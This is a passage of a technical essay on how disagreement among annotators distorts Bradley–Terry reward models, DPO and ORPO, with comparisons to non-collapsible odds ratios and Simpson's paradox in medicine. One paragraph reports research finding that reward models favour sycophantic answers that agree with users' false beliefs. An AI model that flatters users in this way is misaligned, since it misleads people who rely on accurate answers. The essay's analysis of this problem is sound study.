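because each side reduces to the same expression in the three rewards. Averaging over groups happens inside each factor, and a product of averages needn't respect the equality. Their counterexample has two equally common types of user, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three responses and one with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The two products come to 0.0478 and 0.0491. That is enough for a proof, but a developer would never notice the discrepancy. In the essay example they are 0.164 and 0.074.

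*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the same condition in log-odds for any number of responses. A single reward function can reproduce all the win probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the essay example, they add up to 1 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.80. In Shirali and colleagues' counterexample, the sum differs from zero by 0.03.

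This condition is much stricter than the absence of a voting paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. There is no such cycle here, because A beats both B and C, and B and C tie. Raheja and Pochhi list intransitive preferences and differences between annotators as two separate ways to violate the Bradley–Terry model. Differences between annotators are enough by themselves, even if every annotator's preferences are transitive.

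A mixture lacks a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio of the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on offer. In a random utility model, people pick the option with the highest utility, and utilities vary randomly. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the logit model, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case, is the only random utility model with this property. The property justifies inferring the gap between A and B from their results against the essay. When the data mix fans and critics, the inferred gap also depends on the essay.

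Some mixed populations satisfy the condition. If annotators' differences act as logistic noise drawn independently for each comparison, as Sun and colleagues assume, the population follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The model also fits whenever the comparisons form no closed loop, because only a loop can make them inconsistent with a single set of rewards. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model always fits if, for each prompt, the developer independently draws the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another. The reward is then the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A developer who uses a strong model's answers as the chosen responses and a weak model's as the rejected ones can therefore get a perfect fit without learning anything about whether people agree.

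Xing tested for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The log-odds around loops of models differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model can reproduce the votes. Xing attributes such discrepancies to attention, because some differences are harder to spot than others, which stretches the log-odds of some pairs and shrinks those of others. Hidden groups of voters or differences between prompts would have a similar effect, since the votes pool both, and the test does not identify which cause is responsible.

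### The fit depends on which pairs people compare

A developer can fit a Bradley–Terry reward even when no such reward reproduces the data. The reward that minimizes the loss is then a compromise, which takes a few rounds of trial and error to find in the essay example. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the pooled reward for A is about 0.71 higher than for B.

| | In the data | In the fitted model |
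|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| B beats C | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The model is off by about six points on every pair, but it matches each response's overall win rate exactly (64% for A, 38% for B and 47% for C). The match is exact because the derivative of the loss is zero at the fitted rewards, which forces each response's errors to cancel across its opponents. For example, the model underestimates A's win rate against B by about six points and overestimates it against C by the same amount.

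As the loss weights each pair by how often annotators compare it, the compromise moves with the comparison design. These are the gaps with unlimited data from the same fans and critics:

| How often annotators compare A with B | Pooled gap of A over B |
|---|---|
| They compare no other pair | 1.00 |
| Ten times as often as each other pair | 0.95 |
| As often as each other pair | 0.71 |
| A tenth as often as each other pair | 0.32 |
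| Never | 0.20 |

Every annotator in this population has a gap of 1. All but the first of these designs give a smaller estimate, and collecting more data under the same design would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

A least-squares fit of the reward gaps to the three log-odds shows where the compromise comes from. It gives the direct comparison two thirds of the weight and the route through C one third, because that route combines two comparisons. The result is 0.73. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit is slightly lower because it gives less weight to lopsided pairs. Xing similarly describes the ordinary fit, for win probabilities near one half, as a projection of the log-odds that depends as much on the choice of pairs as on the underlying values.

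*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a Bradley–Terry score for ranking language models as the unweighted least-squares fit. This score is unaffected by how often people compared each pair, but it still depends on which other models are ranked. In the essay example, removing C would change A's lead over B from 0.73 to 1.

Little of this shows in the training loss. With equal numbers of comparisons, the lowest average loss any set of probabilities could achieve on these data is 0.654. The fitted reward has a loss of 0.663, about one per cent higher, even though it understates the unanimous gap by 29%.

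*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses this excess loss for reward models that compute the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers representing the response. It splits the excess into two parts. The first comes from information the embedding discards when it gives different responses the same numbers. The second, called the agreement cost, remains even with a perfect embedding because the pooled preferences contradict each other. The paper proves a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the sum around each loop of three.

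They also give a small example in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3. An embedding that can't distinguish two of the responses wrongly predicts an even split between them. A finer embedding removes that error but exposes a loop whose log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, which no reward can fit. They conclude that a richer embedding can make the fit worse. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. But a reward model with a finer embedding can always reproduce the predictions of a coarser one, so its lowest possible loss can't be higher. The higher loss they saw with finer embeddings presumably comes from limits on the reward or on its training. Their result on agreement cost doesn't depend on that conclusion, because even a bigger or better reward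 model can't eliminate a contradiction in its data.

### Contested features shrink most

Most responses in a real preference dataset appear in only one comparison, so loops of three responses are rare. Reward models still connect comparisons because they score all responses using the same features. What a model learns about caution from a question on politics therefore also affects its reward for caution in a medical answer.

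Suppose each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features, with personal weights that follow a normal distribution across the population. For any pair of responses, let m be the average gap and s the standard deviation of the gap across annotators. The shrinkage formula from the medical examples then gives

pooled gap ≈ m / √(1 + 0.346 s²)

The average gap is the difference in features multiplied by the average weights. The spread, s, depends on which features differ. If a pair differs only in features everyone values equally, s is zero and the gap doesn't shrink, but s is large if people disagree about the value of those features. The table shows how much an average gap of 1 shrinks. The last two columns are exact, one for normally distributed gaps and one for two equal groups with gaps of 1 + s and 1 − s.

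| s | Approximate formula | Normal gaps | Two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The formula again does badly when the population has two groups. The first example, with gaps of +3 and −1, is the two-group entry for s = 2. The comparison of A with the essay, with gaps of −2 for fans and +4 for critics, is the two-group entry for s = 3.

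Pooling changes what the reward favours when it shrinks some gaps more than others. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the pooled reward would be the average reward on a smaller scale, and a developer could compensate by lowering β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For an example of uneven shrinkage, annotators might all give accuracy a weight of 1 but give caution weights that average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. The average annotator would value one unit of each equally. Compared with a plain answer, an answer that is one unit more accurate has a pooled gap of 1, but one that is one unit more cautious has a pooled gap of only 0.46. A reward model trained on such pairs would weight accuracy about twice as heavily as caution.

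It would also predict that about 63% of people prefer the accurate answer to the cautious one, but in a direct comparison they would split evenly. The pooled data are again inconsistent, this time between features, and the fitted weights depend on whether the training pairs differ in one feature at a time or pit an answer that is better on one feature against an answer that is better on another.

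The pooled gap also isn't proportional to the features, even though each annotator's gap is. About 63% of these annotators have a positive weight on caution. The share who prefer the more cautious answer can't exceed 63%, no matter how large the difference in caution, so the pooled gap levels off at 0.53. The pooled gap has no such limit for accuracy, because all the annotators agree on it.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard Bradley–Terry reward can represent disagreement only by shrinking its margins. The paper proposes estimating a mean and a variance for each response, then dividing the difference in means by the square root of the summed variances. This has the same effect as the formula above, except on features the two responses share. If both responses are equally cautious, people's disagreement about caution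 cancels out in the comparison, but the paper's method would still shrink the gap because it treats the two utilities as independent.

Shirali and colleagues use a different approximation, which separates the cause of the shrinkage into two factors:

average win probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · s²

Here σ″ measures how the sigmoid bends at the average gap. For positive m it bends downwards, so variance between annotators lowers the win probability. At m = 1 and s = 1, the approximation gives a pooled gap of 0.78, close to the true 0.83. At s = 3, it gives a win probability of 0.32, which would mean that most people prefer the other response, but the true probability is 0.61. The approximation explains the direction of the effect and works for mild disagreement, but not for the sharply contested pairs whose gaps shrink most.

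### DPO and ORPO

The same reward gaps minimize DPO's loss and a reward model's loss, so on the essay data DPO's implied reward for A exceeds that for B by 1, 0.71 or 0.20, depending on the comparison design.

Shirali and colleagues derive the condition that DPO satisfies at this optimum. When alternatives are drawn as in the dataset, each response's average win probability implied by the policy equals its actual average win probability across annotators. The errors balance as they did for A, whose overall record was correct even though each of its individual comparisons was wrong. Shirali and colleagues know of no general closed form for the resulting policy when annotators differ.

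With β at 0.1 again, which pairs annotators compare can determine which response the model usually produces. Suppose 73% of the annotators prefer A to B, and the reference policy is about 150 times likelier to produce B than A, a log-ratio of −5 for A over B. If the annotators compared only A with B, the reward gap of 1 adds 10 to the log-ratio, and the trained model produces A about 150 times as often as B. If the same annotators compared all three pairs equally often, it produces A about eight times as often. If they compared A and B each only with the essay, the gap of 0.20 adds just 2, and the model produces B about nineteen times as often as A.

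These results describe the optimum, which trained models may not reach. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a dataset of chatbot conversations with the choices of three simulated user types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on it. The learned reward agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's implied reward agreed on 67.4%. When they used labels and a loss designed to recover the average reward, both figures rose by 4.3 points. DPO's shortfall in that experiment therefore seems to come only in small part from pooling and more from the difficulty of training.

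Taken alone, ORPO's odds term behaves the same way. On the essay data, the difference between the generation log-odds of A and B settles at 1, 0.71 or 0.20. This holds in practice when developers do supervised fine-tuning in a separate stage, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, because training on the comparisons then uses only the odds term.

In the original method, the supervised term and the odds term have different minima. Suppose a model can give only two one-word answers, A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, and 73% of annotators pick A. The supervised term rewards imitation of the chosen answers, so its minimum is at q = 0.73. The odds term is lowest when A's log-odds exceed B's by 1. With only two answers, this difference is twice A's log-odds, so the minimum is at q = 0.62. Hong and colleagues use weights from 0.1 to 0.25 for the odds term. The full loss has its minimum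 at about q = 0.71 with the lowest weight and 0.68 with the highest.

The supervised term avoids one problem with mixtures because it doesn't force the data onto a single scale. The distribution of chosen responses in pooled data is the average of the distributions that each group would produce, and a flexible language model can represent any such average. But the term counts only wins, so it depends in its own way on which responses are compared and how often. On the essay data with equal numbers of comparisons, A is the chosen response 1.67 times as often as B, a log-ratio of 0.51. If annotators never compare A with B, the ratio falls to 1.10, a log-ratio of 0.10. Adding the supervised term therefore changes ORPO's result but doesn't make it equal to the gap that all the annotators share.

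### What "matches no group" can mean

For one pair that annotators compare directly, the pooled gap matches neither of two groups whose gaps differ. With more groups, it may match one by coincidence. For example, adding a third group with a gap of 0.45 to the groups at +3 and −1 would leave the pooled gap at 0.45, the same as the third group's. The pooled gap always lies within the range of the groups' gaps, and if all groups have the same gap, the pooled gap equals it.

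The claim is true in a stronger sense for strengths inferred from several pairs, because the pooled gap between two responses can differ from every group's gap even when all the groups agree, as with the pooled gaps of 0.71 and 0.20 in a population where everyone's gap is 1. Epidemiologists call this non-collapsibility. It can occur only if the data link the two responses through others and annotators disagree about the responses or features that provide the link.

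When groups disagree about some of the responses, the pooled reward function as a whole will usually match no group's preferences, and it will usually fail to match the population's as well. In the essay example, the fitted reward reproduces none of the three pooled win probabilities. A stayed ahead of B in every version of that example, but the same people judged every comparison. When different people judge different comparisons, pooling can reverse a shared preference as well as weaken it.

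Searches found no published work that explicitly connects Bradley–Terry rewards with collapsibility. Research on preference learning covers most of the relevant ideas, including the average of sigmoids, the loops that no reward can fit and the shrinking margins. Gao and Hastie explain non-collapsibility using the same algebra as the essay example, but they apply it to medical treatments rather than preferences.

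## Can pooling reverse a preference that every group shares?

In the essay example, pooling shrank a gap of 1 to as little as 0.20, but A stayed ahead of B. Reversing the gap would be worse, because the language model would then learn to favour a response that every group likes less. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The sigmoid's curve can't cause a reversal when the same people judge A and B against the same opponent, but one can enter a fitted reward in at least three other ways.

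### Simpson's paradox

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, define the paradox for two groups. Both groups show a clear preference in the same direction, and the merged data show either the opposite preference or none. Edward Simpson's own example, from 1951, is of the second type. It has 52 patients:

| | Men | Women | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived with treatment | 8 of 13 (62%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
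| Survived without treatment | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Odds ratio | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

In this example, treatment raises the odds of survival by 20% among both men and women, but makes no difference in the merged table. Women survive less often than men, and they make up 68% of the treated patients but 42% of the untreated. If the treated and untreated patients each had the same proportion of women as the whole table, the merged odds ratio would be 1.19. Non-collapsibility therefore accounts for the drop from 1.20 to 1.19, and confounding accounts for the drop from 1.19 to 1.00.

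Simpson also used the same counts to describe a pack of 52 playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. In that case the merged table is the right one, because picture cards are as likely to be red as black. The counts alone are therefore not enough to tell which table to believe.

Full reversals happen too. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay cite an analysis of early Covid-19 data in which the overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, although it was lower in Italy within every age group. They also say that the paradox requires group membership to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome, as sex is in Simpson's table. If each group has as many treated as untreated people, the paradox can't occur.

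Some textbooks also use the term Simpson's paradox when pooling only weakens an association. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay exclude that case from their definition. The distinction is useful for rewards because weakening changes how much higher A's reward is than B's, while a reversal changes which of the two is higher.

### A single pair can't reverse

Simpson's paradox needs two rates to compare, such as survival with and without treatment. When annotators compare A directly with B, there is only one rate, the share who pick A. The pooled gap for a single pair always lies within the range of the groups' gaps, so if every group prefers A, the pooled gap also favours A, even if one group supplies 99% of the labels.

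This prevents a reversal in the pooled data on the pair, but not necessarily in the fitted reward, because comparisons with other responses can outweigh the direct comparison.

### Different judges for different comparisons

The essay from the earlier example, C, has a reward of +3 among fans and −3 among critics. Everyone gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Suppose annotators compare A and B only with the essay, and fans supply 90% of the labels for A against C while critics supply 90% of the labels for B against C. Because fans strongly favor the essay and critics strongly disfavor it, A beats it 21% of the time and B beats it 86% of the time. The pooled gap of A over B is therefore about −3.2.

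| Fans' share of A–C labels | Fans' share of B–C labels | A beats C | B beats C | Pooled gap of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 3.98 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.59 | −0.51 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.73 | −1.66 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.86 | −3.18 |

This is ordinary confounding, because different mixes of people judged the two responses. A small imbalance is enough to flip the sign here because non-collapsibility has already shrunk the gap to 0.20. The flip happens once fans supply more than about 53% of the labels for A and less than 47% of those for B. The opposite imbalance inflates the gap to nearly 4.

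Some direct comparisons of A with B would help, but possibly not enough. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, and the two pairs involving the essay kept their 90% imbalance, 73% of annotators would pick A over B. B's fitted reward would still be 0.26 higher than A's. For the two rewards to be equal, annotators would have to compare A with B about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs.

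In real datasets, few responses share an opponent, so confounding is more likely to enter through features. For example, suppose medical experts value detail at +3 per unit and laypeople value it at −3, while both groups value accuracy at +1. Experts ask obscure questions, where the more detailed of two answers tends to be less accurate, while laypeople ask common questions, where it tends to be more accurate. For simplicity, the two answers always differ by one unit of each feature.

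Experts prefer the detailed, less accurate answer by 3 − 1 = 2, so they pick it 88% of the time. Laypeople prefer the short, less accurate answer by the same amount and pick it equally often. The less accurate answer therefore wins 88% of all comparisons in the dataset. A reward that is a weighted sum of the two features fits these data perfectly with a weight of 0 on detail and −2 on accuracy, even though every annotator likes accuracy. If an equal mix of experts and laypeople judged every question, the weight on accuracy would be +0.20, which has the right sign but is too small.

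Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to analyse this problem. They treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment that a labeller receives, and the label as the outcome. They set out conditions that together guarantee that a reward model can predict how people would judge texts they haven't seen. One is that nothing unobserved influences both which texts people judge and what they prefer. They stress that this condition concerns who scores the texts, and that developers can easily break it, for example by letting users write their own prompts and then rate the answers. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like such answers.

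A second condition, called overlap, is that every group must have some chance of judging every kind of text. Otherwise, the data don't show what a group would have chosen for the kinds it never judged. The example of experts and laypeople above violates this condition completely.

HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, has a similar structure. Labellers judged which answer was more helpful in one part and which was more harmless in the other, where the prompts were often attempts to provoke harmful answers. The labeller's objective is therefore correlated with the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as harmlessness judgments on ordinary requests for help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this version to vary how strongly the objective was correlated with the type of prompt.

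When the two matched perfectly in training, all three reward models did well on new examples of the familiar combinations but scored below 55% on the unfamiliar ones, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations rose as the link weakened. These models received the labeller's objective as an input, so knowing which group a label comes from doesn't solve the problem if the groups have judged different things. The experiment shows that a standard dataset has different judges for different texts, which is necessary for pooling to reverse a shared preference, and that this lowers the models' accuracy. It doesn't show such a reversal, since its two objectives often conflict.

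Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest another way the mix of judges could matter. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. People who hold a misconception are more likely to write prompts that contain it, and if they also label the answers, they may prefer the one that agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards learned from such labels are more sycophantic than rewards learned from independent labellers. They found that public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts with a false belief. This is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, since labellers may also favour agreement because it seems kinder.

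### A chain of comparisons

Random assignment gives every pair the same mix of annotators, and it removes this confounding. It doesn't rule out a reversal if A and B are connected only through a chain of other responses. Suppose annotators compare A with D, D with E, and E with B, and half of them belong to each of two groups:

| | Gap in group 1 | Gap in group 2 | Pooled win probability | Pooled gap |
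|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.86 |
| D over E | −4.5 | 0 | 0.26 | −1.07 |
| E over B | −4.5 | 0 | 0.26 | −1.07 |
| A over B (sum) | 1 | 1 | | −0.28 |

Group 1 detests D and dislikes E. Group 2 is indifferent between B, D and E. Both groups prefer A to B by 1, but the pooled reward ranks B above A.

The sign changes because the sigmoid compresses group 1's single large step far more than its two medium ones. Gaps of 5 and 10 both produce near-certain votes, so half of the 10-point preference barely affects the votes. Group 1's two steps in the other direction are each shorter, so they lose less. Together they cancel 9 of the 10 points in group 1's own rewards, but in the pooled data they outweigh the large step.

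A developer would see nothing wrong with the fit. The three comparisons form no loop, so the Bradley–Terry model reproduces all three win probabilities exactly and reaches the lowest loss any model could. But it would predict that 43% of annotators prefer A to B, when 73% do.

A reversal requires at least three comparisons, since a single shared opponent can't reverse the order when the same mix of people judges both responses. The preferences also have to be extreme. If group 1's gaps were 6, −2.5 and −2.5, the pooled gap would shrink to just +0.04 but not reverse. In longer chains, each extra downward step of this kind can add as much as 1.1 to B's apparent lead.

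This reversal cannot happen if annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can assign any reward to each response. For the four responses above, the pooled gap of A over B would then be 0.91. Halpern and colleagues prove the result for any set of responses. As in the essay example, each response's predicted win rate against a random opponent equals its actual win rate (its Borda score). The predicted win rate of a response with reward t is the average of σ(t − r_z) over the opponents z, which rises with t, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their actual win rates. If every group prefers A to B, then A does better than B against each opponent in every group, so A has the higher win rate and the higher reward.

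The proof needs A and B to face the same opponents in the same proportions. Equal frequencies ensure this, but so does drawing both responses independently from the same source, such as one language model, even if that source produces some responses much more often than others. The chain breaks this condition because A meets only D, which group 1 detests, and B meets only E. The proof also needs the same mix of annotators on every pair, which is why equal frequencies didn't prevent the reversal in the confounded version of the essay example.

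### Indirect comparisons in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar task when two drugs have each been tested against a third but not against each other. *The hazards of using hazard ratios from proportional hazard models* lists three requirements for inferring how the two compare. The third drug must be the same in both trials, the patients must be balanced on any characteristic that changes how well the drugs work, and the measure of effect must be transitive, so that the comparisons through the third drug add up to the direct one.

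Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, show that odds ratios can be misleading even when each drug changes the log-odds by the same amount in all patients. They study meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials, and network meta-analysis, which also links treatments that no trial has compared directly. In their example, a treatment lowers the log-odds of lung disease by 0.5 for both smokers and non-smokers. Without the treatment, half the smokers get the disease but only 12% of the non-smokers do. The estimated effect is −0.5 in a trial of smokers and in a trial of non-smokers, but −0.425 in a trial with equal numbers of each. Averaging the three results gives −0.475.

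None of these results has the wrong sign, but comparing such results can rank two treatments in the wrong order. Suppose drug X lowers everybody's log-odds by 1 and drug Y lowers them by 0.9. Suppose also that the only trial of X enrolled Campbell and Jansen's mixed population, while the only trial of Y enrolled just smokers. The estimated effects would be −0.87 for X and −0.9 for Y, so an analyst would conclude that Y is better, although X is better for every patient and both trials were perfectly randomised. Campbell and Jansen warn that the problem may grow when a mixed-population trial is the only link between two treatments, because its shrunken odds ratio then affects every comparison that relies on the link.

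They nevertheless suspect that the bias is usually small compared with sampling error. In simulated trials with 1,000 patients per arm, the standard model estimated an effect of −0.458, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to −0.34. A model that allowed for the mixed population estimated −0.492, which is closer to the truth but well within the standard model's interval. They expect the bias to matter most when baseline risks differ widely between groups, when the mixed populations are very diverse, and when a large share of the trials enrol such populations.

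That reassurance applies only partly to preference data. Anonymous annotators are nearly always a mixed population, and large datasets reduce the sampling error that hides the bias in small trials. The smokers and non-smokers differ by 2 on the log-odds scale, while the fans and critics of the essay differ by 6. Only data can show whether real annotators disagree that much.

In medicine, even merged odds ratios add up correctly along a chain of treatments if all the trials draw on the same population. Each treatment then has a single overall risk, and the log-odds ratio for two treatments is the difference between the log-odds of their risks, so the intermediate terms cancel. Preference data have no such number for each response, only a win probability for each pair. The chain from A to B could therefore give the wrong result even when the same people judged every pair in it.

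### Rewards with too little freedom

Halpern and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward model can give each response its own reward. Real reward models compute rewards from features, so changing the reward of one response changes the rewards of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate unanimity. The fitted reward can rank response B above response A even though everyone prefers A.

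An example based on their construction shows how. Two thirds of annotators like detail and warmth equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Each annotator always picks the response with the higher personal reward, and annotators compare each pair of the responses P, Q and R equally often.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Reward for two thirds | Reward for one third | Fitted reward |
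|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S (not in the data) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.47 |

P is more detailed than Q and equally warm, and two thirds of annotators prefer it. Q is both more detailed and warmer than R, and the same share prefer Q. The extra warmth seems to have had no effect on preferences, so the best fit gives detail a weight of 0.47 and warmth a weight of zero. The language model then produces S, which is less detailed than R but warmer. Both groups prefer S to R, but the fitted reward scores S 0.47 lower than R.

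Comparisons between S and the other responses would correct this fit. Ge and colleagues' theorem is stronger, because it covers cases where every annotator has ranked all the responses, including the pair they agree on. Their proof adds a near-copy of each response. The copy of R differs from R by a tiny step in a direction that every annotator likes but that lowers the fitted reward. Because the step is so small, only enormous weights could create a sizeable reward gap between R and its copy, and those weights would produce far larger gaps on the pairs that annotators disagree about. The minimum of the loss therefore stays close to where it was, with the unanimous pair in the wrong order. This reversal isn't specific to the logistic curve, because the theorem holds for a wide class of convex losses. It also doesn't come from the comparison design, because every pair appears equally often.

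Ge and colleagues contrast this with *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020), which lets every option have its own reward. In that setting, the Bradley–Terry model respects unanimity but doesn't always follow the majority.

Using a more flexible reward model doesn't remove this possibility, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They construct violations for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more units and suitably bounded parameters. Three annotators and two features are enough in each case. In their account, disagreement between annotators penalises large reward gaps, which keeps the weights small. Pairs that are common or differ greatly have the most influence on how the fit uses those weights, so a unanimous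 pair that differs only slightly, in an unusual direction, has little influence.

Their constructions need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for one of degree 10. For any fixed set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each one its own reward, and then Halpern and colleagues' proof applies again. Modern reward models have billions of parameters and usually adjust their features during training, so they are much closer to that level of flexibility than a weighted sum of two features is. But they also have to score responses that nobody has compared, as with S, and the proof doesn't cover those.

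Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical, and neither they nor Hollender and Kraiczy measure how often trained reward models violate unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports fewer violations with a new fitting algorithm than with a linear Bradley–Terry model, in tests that included real preference data. Large groups of annotators rarely agree perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the annotators. A violation then means that one response can receive a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more harmful.

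## Is the pooled strength biased, or does it answer a different question?

In the essay example, every annotator preferred A to B by a reward gap of 1, and pooling cut the gap to as little as 0.20. Whether the pooled gap is biased depends on what the analyst meant to measure (the estimand). When an odds ratio shrinks in the same way, many epidemiologists don't call the smaller figure biased, because the marginal and conditional odds ratios are different estimands.

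### The case for each odds ratio

Greenland, Robins and Pearl consider the marginal odds ratio unbiased unless someone reads it as the effect within a stratum or on an individual. In their 1999 example, the treatment multiplies the population's odds by 2.25. A doctor would be wrong to tell a patient that it would multiply her own odds by 2.25, because the odds ratio is 2.67 in both strata. This mistake is easy to make because the risk difference for a population is the average of its members' risk differences, and odds ratios don't average this way.

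Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021) explain in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* that the marginal odds ratio describes the effect for a person picked at random, while the conditional odds ratio describes the effect for specific people or groups. They warn that comparing the two directly is like comparing coefficients on different scales.

Some biostatisticians reply that hardly anyone needs the marginal figure. Doctors treat one patient at a time and usually know the patient's age and sex, so an odds ratio that averages over both leaves out information they have. These statisticians also argue that non-collapsibility is not a defect, since it comes from the logistic curve, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and so lets one odds ratio describe a treatment's effect on every patient. A risk difference or risk ratio has to vary between patients simply to keep probabilities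 within that range.

Didelez and Stensrud (2022), in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures*, take the opposite view. They find odds ratios awkward to interpret and prefer differences in absolute risk, though they add that being collapsible doesn't make a measure meaningful. They note that in a randomised trial the two odds ratios at least agree when the treatment has no effect. Pooled rewards lack even this guarantee. In the chain of comparisons from A to D to E to B, suppose group 1's gaps are 9, −4.5 and −4.5, while group 2's are all zero. Everyone is then indifferent between A and B, but B's pooled reward is 1.04 higher than A's.

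### Two decisions

Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2024) write in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* that some of them had argued in print for conditional effects and others for marginal ones. They now think both sides overlooked that the two effects can rank treatments differently. The average conditional effect shows which treatment helps individuals most on average, and the marginal effect shows which treatment leads to the fewest bad outcomes in total. The rankings agree if each treatment changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount, but they can conflict if effects vary between patients.

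In one of their hypothetical examples, a quarter of patients carry a biomarker, a measurable trait that affects their risk and their response to treatment. The table gives the number of harmful events among 1,000 patients on each of three drugs, here called X, Y and Z.

| Drug | 750 patients without the biomarker | 250 patients with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 89 | 42 | 131 |
| Y | 13 | 144 | 157 |
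| Z | 137 | 6 | 143 |

Drug Y has the best average conditional effect and is the best choice for three quarters of the patients. Drug X has the fewest events, so it has the best marginal effect, but it isn't the best drug for any patient. Giving Y to patients without the biomarker and Z to those with it would result in only 19 events. Phillippo and colleagues think either criterion can be justified, and that a conflict between them is a warning that one treatment may not suit everyone.

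In the most recent contribution, *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026) consider health systems that must decide whether to pay for a drug for all eligible patients. This decision requires a marginal effect, the average benefit across the population. Jansen and colleagues recommend calculating it from conditional effects, by predicting each simulated patient's outcome from that patient's own characteristics and averaging only at the end. Models that average their inputs first can give the wrong answer even if all the inputs come from the right population.

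A pooled Bradley–Terry fit averages fans and critics of the essay into one win probability per pair, then subtracts log-odds to infer the gap between A and B. If we instead worked out each group's preference between A and B before averaging, we would get 73% for A in both groups. The average would also be 73%, which gives the correct gap of 1.

### Taking a result to another population

A trial's result is transportable if it still holds for people who weren't in the trial. Remiro-Azócar, Phillippo and colleagues (2025), in *Marginal and conditional summary measures*, show that the marginal odds ratio depends on the full distribution of everything that affects patients' risk, including factors that don't change how well the treatment works. Estimating a marginal odds ratio within a single trial usually takes fewer assumptions than estimating a conditional one, but transporting it probably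 takes stronger assumptions. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues express no preference between the two.

*Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) simulates a comparison of two drugs whose effects depend on patients' characteristics in the same way. The conditional log-odds ratio between the drugs carried over to new populations without bias, but the marginal one did not.

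Pooled rewards have the same weakness. When A and B are compared through the essay, the pooled gap of A over B is 0.20 if half the annotators are fans of the essay, 0.48 if 90% are, and 0.90 if 99% are, although each annotator's own gap is always 1. A reward learned from a company's contractors could therefore be wrong for its users, even if the two groups agree completely about A and B, because the groups contain different shares of people who like long essays.

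Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) made the much bolder claim in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* that the odds ratio measures effect size independently of how common the outcome is, and should replace the risk ratio in trials. If 60% of untreated patients have an outcome, no treatment can have a risk ratio above 1.67, so risk ratios tend towards 1 as outcomes become more common. Odds ratios have no such ceiling. Across 140,620 trials, Doi and colleagues found no association between the odds ratio and the frequency of the outcome.

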